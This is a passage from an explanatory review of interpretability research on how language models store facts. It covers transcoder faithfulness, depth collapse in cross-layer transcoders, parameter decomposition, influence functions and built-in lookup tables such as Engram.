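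$$m(f, p) = \text{ReLU}\left(y_f(p) \cdot \hat{p} - \max_{j \le 3}\, y_f(p) \cdot e_j\right)$$

Here $y_f(p)$ is what the latent writes on $p$, $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length 1, and $e_j$ is the direction of output $j$. A latent that writes only the first output scores 0, and one that writes all of $p$ scores $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73$.

A transcoder can learn a datapoint feature that the layer lacks only if its training data repeats the data point and its training rewards sparsity. Rewarding sparsity favours the datapoint feature because it needs only one active latent on $p$, while the faithful solution needs three. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features appeared.

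Both conditions hold for a famous name in any ordinary transcoder, so we should expect a latent for "Michael Jordan" whether or not the layer has a separate entry for him. This is an inference from the toy model. Olah points out that real models very likely do memorise some data points, and for those a datapoint feature is correct.

The comparison with names is also imperfect. The absolute-value rule gives the right answer for $p$, but no rule gives an athlete's sport from an uninformative name, so the model must have stored the fact somewhere. A latent for the athlete is therefore right to treat the fact as memorised, but it can still misrepresent how the model stores it, for example by showing a single entry where the model uses several steps or many shared neurons.

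### Matching the Jacobian

In the toy example, the layer and the datapoint feature give the same output on $p$ but respond differently to small changes in it. The Jacobian captures this difference. For the first three inputs and outputs, with $\lambda = 1$ again, the two Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

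The datapoint feature makes each output depend on all three inputs, whereas in the layer each output depends only on its own input. Six of the nine entries relating inputs to outputs are therefore wrong, even though the output is exactly right.

Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the transcoder's training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|_2^2$$

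The left side takes a lot of compute for a real layer, while the right side takes little because it needs only the effect of each matrix on random vectors $v$.

Comparing Jacobians is reasonable because a ReLU layer's Jacobian is the sum of each active neuron's output vector times its input vector. It therefore reflects the weights but ignores differences that don't affect the computation, such as the order of the neurons. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the latents for the three inputs remained slightly off.

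However, a transcoder can keep its sparsity penalty low by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but still have steep gradients. Olah found that a penalty closer to counting active latents reduced this problem.

Superposition may also make a perfect match to the Jacobian undesirable. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things those neurons help represent. A perfect match would copy the nine irrelevant components too. This could be a serious problem for facts, because in the dense fact stores that researchers have built by hand, each neuron is involved in storing a huge number of facts. Much of the Jacobian at "Michael Jordan" might therefore have nothing to do with him.

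Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, still presents Jacobian matching as a proposed solution rather than an established one.

Jacobians describe only very small changes to the input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested larger ones by replacing words with synonyms or rephrasing whole sentences. They took a region $\mathcal{H}$ containing the vectors that such changes produce at a layer, and looked for the smallest $\delta$ for which they could prove that

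$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_{\infty} \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

In GPT-2, both this bound and the largest difference actually found grew in later layers, so the growth isn't just a weakness of the proof method. The gap was generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs, as expected, since an SAE only has to reproduce its own input.

The active latents also changed. In Gemma 2 2B, Ladner and Althoff compared a transcoder's 20 most active latents before and after replacing one word with a synonym. On average, 57% of all the latents that appeared in either set appeared in both. The synonyms were chosen to do damage, and some of the difference may be correct, because the original model can also respond differently to a synonym. The experiment doesn't isolate facts about entities, but it shows that good reconstruction of ordinary text guarantees little.

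### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

An ordinary transcoder can't depart too far from the model's mechanism, because it has to reproduce each layer's output in turn. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom, because a latent in an early layer can write directly to later ones. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show that this freedom can lead a CLT to replace a two-step computation with a lookup table.

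They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computed

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

Exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and the same goes for $g$ and $h$ with $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if both XORs are true:

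| $a, b, c, d$ | $e, f, g, h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| −1, 1, 1, −1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the outputs of both layers. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding outputs. Separate transcoders for each layer also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but kept both steps of the computation.

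The CLT gives the correct output for every input, so its mistake shows only when we intervene on the network. Suppose the input is (1, −1, 1, −1), and we set $e$ to zero between the two layers. In the original network, $i$ drops from 1 to 0. The CLT still predicts 1, because it computes $i$ directly from the inputs and ignores $e$.

The training loss favours this shortcut, which Lange and colleagues call depth collapse. When the expression is true, a transcoder that keeps both steps needs at least one active latent in each layer, but the CLT needs only one in total. Under TopK selection, an active latent can write to more layers with no added penalty. JumpReLU CLTs usually have a penalty based on the length of all the latent's decoder vectors joined together, so writing to more layers adds only a little. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the joined vector has length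 $\sqrt{16} = 4$, whereas 16 separate latents would have a total length of 16.

A shortcut is sometimes accurate. CLTs exist because several layers often strengthen the same feature, and in that case one latent can fairly summarise what they do. Lange and colleagues suggest testing whether the layers do more than this by cutting the connection between them. The cut should break the behaviour if a later layer transforms what an earlier one computed.

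Google DeepMind had already made such cuts in Pythia's athlete circuit, and performance fell. This suggests that the circuit has real intermediate steps, though the team warned that the dependence could be trivial. If it isn't trivial, a CLT that represented each athlete with one early latent that wrote the sport to all later layers would misrepresent the circuit. The early latent for the words "Michael Jordan" in Anthropic's graph could be such a shortcut, but nobody has tested this.

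In real models, the evidence for depth collapse is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and separate transcoders on GPT-2. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the CLT's contributions to the predicted word came from latents in the first two layers, whereas the separate transcoders' contributions built up steadily through the model. However, the two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different developers, so other differences in training may have contributed to this result.

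Lange and colleagues propose penalising each decoder vector separately, or letting each latent write only to the next few layers, but they had not tested either remedy systematically. Another researcher who tried the separate penalty on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active latents were distributed across layers.

### Two accounts of the MIT licence

Lange and colleagues also compared the two kinds of transcoder on a text that Gemma-2-2B has memorised, the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty.

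In the separate transcoders, two groups of late-layer latents combined to produce this answer. One group promoted forms of the word "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted verbs in the same form, such as "edit", "build" and "install". The first group received input from latents for software licences and for "and/or", and had some direct connections from words in the licence. Lange and colleagues interpret this as general grammar plus a small memorised correction.

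The CLT's graph also had latents that promoted "sell", but they depended mostly on latents in the first two layers, which either identified individual tokens or were active nearly everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list latents. On this evidence, the model simply looks up the next word of the licence.

To test whether the verb-list latents were specific to the licence, Lange and colleagues generated 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Reversing their effect at moderate strength made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence, the same intervention produced words such as "publishing" and "printing".

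These results are good evidence that the latents' directions affect grammar in the original model, but they don't prove that the model uses the same steps when it recites the licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right, in which case the model recites by lookup and the intermediate structure is an artefact of the separate transcoders. They can't rule this out without knowing the real circuit.

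The grammar account resembles what Du and colleagues found in small transformers, which computed a rule's answer and then overrode it for memorised exceptions. But English grammar helps a model predict the next word of a licence, whereas no general knowledge helps it predict the sport of an unfamiliar "Michael Duncan". The disagreement over the licence therefore shows only that the choice of transcoder can decide whether recall looks like pure lookup. The CLT could be wrong about the licence and still be right about facts that really are pure lookup.

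### Latents that copy neurons

Separate transcoders also have faithfulness problems. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many of the most active latents were close copies of single neurons in the original layer.

A latent counts as a neuron feature if its encoder is similar to the direction a neuron responds to and its decoder is similar to that neuron's output vector. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. About two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the latents in one family of transcoders, but 58% to 83% of all activations.

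Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the other latents have a weaker claim to describe the layer. One reason is the Jacobian. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of each active latent's decoder $d_f$ times its encoder $e_f$, and they compared this with the layer's Jacobian by cosine similarity:

$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{\langle J_{\text{TC}},\, J_{\text{MLP}}\rangle_F}{\|J_{\text{TC}}\|_F\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F}$$

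In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3. The neuron features alone had the same alignment, and the remaining latents alone had only about 0.05.

The other latents also depended more on the random starting weights. Most TopK latents that reappeared when these weights changed were neuron features, except in the widest dictionary. In one TopK transcoder, the encoders of the other latents still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting values after training. When each encoder instead started at a neuron's direction, the share with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy. Two transcoders can therefore predict a layer's output almost equally well with very different latents.

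But the result for random starting weights depends strongly on the training method. These are the counts for three transcoders of layer 22, each with about 262,000 latents:

| Transcoder | Neuron features | Latents that reappear with another random start |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| TopK, second training program | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| JumpReLU, second training program | 13,000 | 67,000 |

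At least 54,000 latents in the JumpReLU transcoder were therefore reproducible without copying a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate what these latents represent. Some could be latents for phrases or names, so a latent without a matching neuron is not necessarily arbitrary.

Some latents combine a few neurons in a useful way. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them represents only "red". One also responds to "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to similar-sounding words such as "teddy". A transcoder had latents that responded specifically to "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors matched the decoder of one of these latents with a similarity of 0.85. The transcoder seems to have separated out something that the layer represents with several neurons.

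Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two published CLTs. The less a latent resembled a neuron, the more of its output it wrote to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. Latents unlike any neuron generally had more than 80% of their squared decoder length in later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections aren't faithful, which would fit the depth collapse that Lange and colleagues describe. This is weaker evidence than the toy model, because a feature that several layers build together might not resemble any single neuron in the first of them, and a latent that writes to all those layers would then be correct.

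### Phrases and names in early layers

Pythia looks up an athlete's sport in roughly the first fifth of its layers, and neuron features are usually less common in the first half of a model. These are their shares of all active latents in some of the 13 transcoders:

| Transcoder | First half of the layers | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
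| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B (CLT) | 43% | 35% |

The last two are exceptions, but in Gemma 3 4B the share was close to zero in the earliest layers. In attribution graphs, at most a third of the latents in the early layers were neuron features, and keeping only the most influential latents usually lowered this share.

Transcoders also had their clearest advantage over neurons in early layers. In the phrase test on Gemma 3 4B, transcoder latents picked out about three-quarters of the two-word phrases, while single neurons picked out none. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected phrases whose words occur together much more often than by chance, such as "social security". These phrases meet both of Olah's conditions, since they recur thousands of times in ordinary text and using one latent per phrase is very sparse. The transcoder could have learned the phrase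 latents even if the layer processes these phrases no differently from other pairs of words.

Some evidence suggests that the layer does treat them differently. Eight neurons together detected the phrases slightly better than the best single latent, so the information is present in the layer, although a trained detector can also pick up information that the layer doesn't use. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, splits each MLP layer into many blocks of neurons and runs only a few of them on each token, so it can have far more neurons for the same amount of computation. Its best neurons passed the phrase test for 20.1% of phrases, so training seems to produce some neurons that specialise in phrases when a model has enough of them. Smaller models may represent the same phrases by sharing neurons, and a transcoder latent might recover what they share. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure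 how far the original model represents the features behind the phrase latents.

Their conclusions are about latents in general and come mostly from ordinary web text. They did not study latents for people or compare the Jacobians of well-known and obscure names, so it is an inference that latents for athletes mostly belong to the group that doesn't copy neurons. This is plausible for Pythia, where no single neuron seemed responsible for Michael Jordan, but it may be wrong for the most famous entities in models such as Qwen2.5-7B, where Yona and colleagues found early neurons that seemed specific to one entity.

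Latents for athletes could align poorly with the Jacobian and still be faithful. If a layer stores facts densely, a latent for one name should look unlike any single neuron. It could also have little overlap with the Jacobian, because most of the Jacobian would come from what the same neurons do for other facts.

Invented names would make a better test. "Michael Duncan", which combines Jordan's first name with Duncan's surname, seldom appears in training text, so the transcoder has had little chance to learn how the layer responds to it. If the layer's neurons store facts about Jordan and Duncan in shared form, the layer may output fragments of facts about both players when it processes the invented name. A transcoder with one latent per player would have no active player latent for that name and might miss those fragments. Comparing the layer's output with the transcoder's on many such names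 would show whether the latents describe how the layer stores facts or only what it outputs for real people.

### A model whose parts are known

Disputes about faithfulness are hard to settle in real models because nobody knows the true parts. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model in which they do. It has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer computes

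$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\, \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\, x))$$

with 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 can be active on a token. This forces the neurons to specialise. One responds to loud noises, for example, and another to the moral at the end of a story. To test how interpretable they were, the researchers had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 86.6% accurate, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well, and 50% for guessing.

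Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving both the same number of latents and the same sparsity as the layer itself. For each true neuron with output vector $v_i$, they found the latent whose decoder $r_j$ was most similar, and averaged the results over all $N$ neurons:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, r_j)$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, 0.01 compared with 0.038. It did better in every variation tested, including two other sparsity levels and two other ways of enforcing sparsity.

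This is surprising, because the SAE seems to have the easier task. It receives the vector it has to reproduce, and that vector is a sum of eight neurons' outputs. Korznikov and colleagues think the SAE can find other directions that add up to the right vector, whereas the transcoder has fewer possible solutions because it also has to predict from the input which parts should be active.

The result is direct evidence that a transcoder can recover much of a layer's real mechanism, which studies of unfaithful latents might lead readers to doubt. But the conditions were extremely favourable, because the layer had the same form as the transcoder and the researchers knew how many latents to use. Even then, the average similarity was 0.709, well short of a perfect match, although the reconstruction error was only 1%.

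A low error can coexist with much worse recovery. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary gated MLPs of different widths to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B with 10,240 neurons, and counted how many of the original neurons had a close copy:

| Neurons in the imitation | Original neurons copied |
|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The smallest imitation still accounted for about 85% of the variance in the layer's output, and the neurons it copied tended to be those with the strongest average activity. A transcoder has more units than the layer it imitates, but if the layer stores more facts than the transcoder has latents, the transcoder could likewise copy some facts and miss others.

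Korznikov and colleagues also compressed their sparse layer into a dense one with 1,024 neurons, which is closer to a real model. On average, each original neuron's activity was associated mainly with about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron's with about 150 original ones. Training a transcoder on the dense layer would show whether it can recover known parts from superposition. Applying this test to facts about people would require a larger sparse model, because one trained on simple children's stories stores almost no facts about the world.

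## If lookup has no readable parts, how should it be described?

At the end of the athlete project, Nanda and colleagues suggested studying the vector that the early MLP layers produce instead of asking how those layers find a fact. Other researchers have kept looking for different kinds of parts inside the weights, studied the training data, or built models that keep their facts in a visible table.

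### Treating early layers as an embedding table

Every language model begins with a literal lookup table, its token embeddings, which has about 50,000 rows in a model like Pythia. Researchers study the vectors in this table and may find a direction for positive sentiment or for tokens that begin with a space. They don't try to explain how the table gets from "Jordan" to its vector, because training set those numbers directly. Nanda and colleagues proposed treating roughly the first 10% to 20% of a model's layers the same way, as a lookup that turns a name into a multi-token embedding, and starting interpretation from that embedding.

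A table of prompts and answers could accurately describe a whole language model, but it would be useless. The team replies that the early layers have far fewer inputs to cover, because what they do at the end of a name depends mostly on the name, and there are far fewer known names than possible prompts.

We lose little by adopting the proposal if the computation people care about happens after the lookup, as the team expected. Anthropic's Dallas prompt illustrates how this could work, since the researchers could find and change the intermediate answer "Texas" without explaining how the model had retrieved it.

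A commenter on the series hoped that no "interesting" cognition depends largely on uninterpretable memorisation. Even if we never learn how a model builds up the facts behind some dangerous capability, or what all of those facts are, we might still recognise the circuits that use them. The commenter compared this to the Go program AlphaGo, whose play people can mostly explain by its search through possible moves and its training against itself, without interpreting its networks.

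This works only if models have a boundary between lookup and the rest of their computation, and they may not. In Pythia, the team could have ended the lookup almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15. Du and colleagues trained small transformers that stored false answers by adjusting neurons that were still computing the true ones. If a model solves part of a problem by recalling something similar, a researcher who ignores the lookup also ignores part of the reasoning.

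### Separating memorised from general weights

One test of the boundary is to damage the memorised part of a model and see whether its reasoning survives. Merullo and colleagues did this by removing the MLP weight components with low average curvature, which few inputs rely on. Their cleanest test used an image classifier, because there they could decide what the model had to memorise. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, then edited two of the trained model's MLP layers:

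| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels the model reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| True labels it gave for the same images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

Nothing in an image predicts a random label, so the model can only memorise it. The edit removed nearly all of this memorisation and improved performance on new images. After the edit, the model also gave the true label for most of the mislabelled images, so its weights still contained much of what it needed to classify them correctly.

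In the language model OLMo-2 7B, the same kind of edit cut exact recitation of historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. It worked well on text from the same source as its examples, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The curvature edit needs such examples only to choose which layers to edit. However, it made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

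The edit impaired the model's arithmetic but not its logical reasoning. On a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and reached the same three numbers (20, 80 and 160), but added them to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

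This only partly supports the commenter's hope. The plan for solving the sheep problem survived, and a person could have followed it, but the answer depended on narrow components that nobody has interpreted. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether those components hold memorised sums or a precise procedure used for few inputs.

Curvature also gives a very coarse description of memory. It ranks weight components by how widely the model uses them, but it doesn't identify a component for Michael Jordan or show what any single component stores.

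### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition aims for that finer description. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A separate network estimates how much each piece matters at each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by some value between $g$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay the same. It picks some of these values at random and others by searching for the combination that changes the output most. A penalty on $g$ keeps the number of important pieces small.

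A transcoder replaces the layer's neurons with its own latents. Splitting the original weight matrices into pieces instead keeps the original nonlinearities, so an explanation in terms of those pieces refers to the weights the layer computes with.

Parameter decomposition looks promising for stored facts because each fact in an associative memory is one outer product, which has the form of a piece. We can't recover these outer products from the matrix alone, but parameter decomposition also uses information about which pieces each input needs. Ideally, it would find one piece per name, with $g = 1$ on that name and 0 elsewhere.

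That is an inference from the algebra, and the same algebra contains a problem. Facts with the same answer merge:

$$u_{\text{basketball}}\, e_{\text{Jordan}}^{\top} + u_{\text{basketball}}\, e_{\text{Duncan}}^{\top} = u_{\text{basketball}}\, (e_{\text{Jordan}} + e_{\text{Duncan}})^{\top}$$

The right side is again a single piece, so the method could store every basketball player in one piece without using more pieces per token. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed this problem in a different toy example and added a penalty that rises slightly faster than a piece's frequency of use, so two rare pieces are penalised less than one common piece. It is unknown whether the penalty would separate thousands of athletes.

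They tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 mattered at a typical token. When they replaced all four MLP layers at once, the model's predictions worsened less than with transcoders or CLTs at similar sparsity. But the methods had different training goals, and this clear advantage disappeared when they matched those goals.

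The decomposition is also far from exact. With the unimportant pieces switched off, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after a tenth of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations could still severely degrade the output, although Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such a search would be desirable.

Their two detailed case studies cover gendered pronouns and closing brackets, and they also manually edited how the model predicts emotions. None of this tests stored facts. Also, if 10,000 pieces had to cover everything the model does, few would be left for individual names.

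### A larger unit than the latent

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replace the MLP layer, as a transcoder does, but with larger units. They call the result a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The first factor, $\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$, works like a latent's activation and is zero for most transforms on any given token. A transcoder latent would multiply it by a fixed output vector, but here that vector depends on the input, because $V_t$ compresses $x$ to a short list of numbers and $U_t$ expands them again. The length of that list is the transform's rank, which was between 32 and 512 in the best runs on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

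One transform can therefore replace many latents when different inputs need the same operation. The motivating example is addition, where a linear map might replace a set of lookup latents such as "_6 + _9".

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the output better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. Both had the same number of active units, which favours MOLTs because one active transform has many more weights than one active latent. But MOLTs also did better when both had the same total number of parameters.

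MOLTs' Jacobians also matched the original layer's much better than transcoders' did. Lindsey and colleagues measured this on the 18-layer model, where the match got worse as transcoders grew but stayed more stable for MOLTs. One reason is that each active latent adds a rank-one matrix to a transcoder's Jacobian, so 100 active latents give a rank of at most 100, however complicated the layer is. A single MOLT transform can contribute a rank of 512.

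It is fairly easy to see when a transform is active. One responds to full stops, for instance, and another to Spanish text. It is harder to interpret what a transform does to its input. In one case, a latent for France activated a latent for Paris through a transform that also seemed to mean "France", so the transform added nothing to the explanation. The researchers call the work preliminary and many of the results incomplete.

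MOLTs may help much less with memorised facts. A shared transform saves space when many inputs need the same operation, but knowing that "Michael Jordan" maps to "basketball" doesn't help determine the next athlete's sport. A single transform could still store many athletes' sports, because $U_t V_t$ is a matrix and can act as an associative memory. The description would then be accurate and compact, but, as with a more powerful encoder, the lookup table would only have moved inside the transform. This is an inference, since the published comparisons cover text in general and don't examine facts separately.

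Lindsey and colleagues suggest that an SAE's error might break down into pairs, each made of a common latent from the previous layer and a common transform that acts on it. This decomposition could recover a rare concept with familiar parts, but probably not an arbitrary link between a name and a sport.

### Asking which text taught the fact

Google DeepMind suggested that even if nobody can explain how a network produces a fact, it may still be possible to explain *why*, by finding the training text responsible. The answer is trivial for a model trained directly on a list of facts, but it could be informative for a language model, because it picks up facts while learning to predict text in general.

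The usual tool is the influence function. It estimates how the model's loss on a query $z'$ would change if a training text $z$ had been absent:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The two gradients show how to change the weights so that the model predicts each text better. The score is high when learning from $z$ also helps the model predict $z'$. $H$ is the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse emphasises directions that few texts depend on. If memorised material lies mostly in such directions, as Merullo and colleagues found, this correction should matter for facts.

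Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the method finds the right sentences. They trained a GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia and checked it on facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They then removed every sentence that named both parts of a fact the model had learned, along with sentences that named only one part if that part was fairly uncommon, and trained a second model on the remaining text.

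Their figures imply that about 400 of the roughly 660 learned facts survived this removal. The test ranks a fixed list of possible answers, so a model can sometimes answer correctly from general expectations or because a competing answer has become less likely. The filter may also have missed some sentences. Whatever the cause, a correct answer was often poor evidence that the model had memorised a sentence stating the fact.

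The remaining 261 facts did depend on the removed text, and the researchers used them to test influence functions. On average, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact named both of its parts. With K-FAC, the curvature approximation Merullo and colleagues used, the figure was 19%, and another 66% of the top sentences named only one part. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because the method's length adjustment favours very short texts. The version with no curvature correction did worst.

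A sentence that names only Paris may still be relevant to a question about the capital of France, because it may teach the model to recognise Paris or make "Paris" a likelier answer in general. But a list of such sentences is a poor explanation of a particular fact. These models were small and each was trained only once, although results for larger models are also weak. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that a standard keyword search was better than an influence method at retrieving text that states a fact.

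Repeated facts are also hard to trace to individual training sentences. If thousands of sentences mention that Jordan played basketball, removing one changes almost nothing, so each has little influence even though together they taught the model the fact. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) describes a related problem with near-duplicates. It argues that a text's influence on the model's prediction of that same text may not capture memorisation, and instead computes the influence of every training example on every target.

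Even a perfect influence function would not explain the mechanism. We could use it to find out which articles taught the model about Jordan, but not whether the model stores the fact in one layer or five, or whether a transcoder represents it correctly.

### Swapping one fact store for another

If someone chooses which facts an MLP stores, there is less need to interpret its neurons, because the list of facts already describes its contents. Garcia and colleagues tried this with a one-layer transformer, using made-up facts about books and their authors. They trained an MLP to store the facts, froze it, and trained the rest of the transformer around it. To change some facts, they trained a new MLP on the revised list and replaced the old one with it, without training the rest of the transformer again.

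The score measured whether the edited facts changed, the others stayed the same, and the changes carried over to rephrased prompts. With 10% of the facts edited, swapping scored 0.999 out of 1, while the best ordinary editing method scored 0.550. Predictions for the rest of the text barely got worse. In a similar test with an MLP built by formula, swapping scored above 0.98, compared with 0.847 for the best alternative.

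Swapping the MLP also avoids a problem with retraining, because nothing of the old store remains. In the discussion of the athlete project, one reader suggested retraining Pythia's five lookup layers with a single athlete's sport changed, to see which weights moved. The reply was that training might leave the old fact in place and add something elsewhere to cancel it, in which case the changed weights would not show where the original fact was.

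However, the method requires a complete list of what the MLP should store. Garcia and colleagues had one because they invented the facts. Nobody has such a list for Pythia's early layers, which also do other work. We also can't tell from a one-layer model whether swapping would work when later layers combine several facts.

### Giving the model an actual table

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has built a lookup table into the architecture itself. In their module, Engram, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, take the last two tokens and the last three tokens at each position and use a fixed hash function to turn each group into row numbers. Leaving out a minor smoothing step, the model then computes

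$$e = \text{the stored rows}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h) \cdot \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, W_V e$$

where $h$ is the residual stream vector and $\alpha$ is a gate between 0 and 1. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, the gate moves towards zero.

This is the hash-and-lookup mechanism that Google DeepMind looked for in Pythia, with different row numbers for "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan". Different pairs can still land on the same row by accident, so Engram does eight lookups for each group of tokens, each with its own hash function and table. Two pairs that collide in one table will seldom collide in the others.

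Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary models waste their early layers on rebuilding such a table. They cite Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), who had a model describe in words its internal state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The description was of the country Wales in the first layers, a title by layer 4, and Diana herself by layer 6. These intermediate states are readable, unlike those in the athlete lookup, perhaps because "Wales" and "Princess of Wales" mean something on their own.

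One experiment tested whether a lookup table relieves a model's early layers of work. It compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each and the same amount of computation per token. One had fewer experts to make room for a table of 5.7 billion parameters. At the last token of named entities, the layer 5 vectors in the model with the table most resembled the vectors at about layer 12 in the other model. Its early layers also came closer to the final prediction than the other model's did. These results fit the claim, although similar vectors don't prove that the model has skipped the same steps.

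The effects on performance were less obvious:

| Test | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The table improved reasoning more than factual recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers no longer assembling names and phrases, which leaves more of the model's depth for later processing. If so, lookup and reasoning compete for the same layers in an ordinary model, even if they use different mechanisms.

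Switching the table off after training left the model with only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. On TriviaQA it did far worse than the model that had never had a table, so it must have come to rely on the table for those facts. Some of the loss may come from running the model in a state that never occurred in training, but reading comprehension fell much less under the same change. This is the best evidence so far that much of a model's factual recall can be kept separate from its other abilities, at least when its architecture encourages it.

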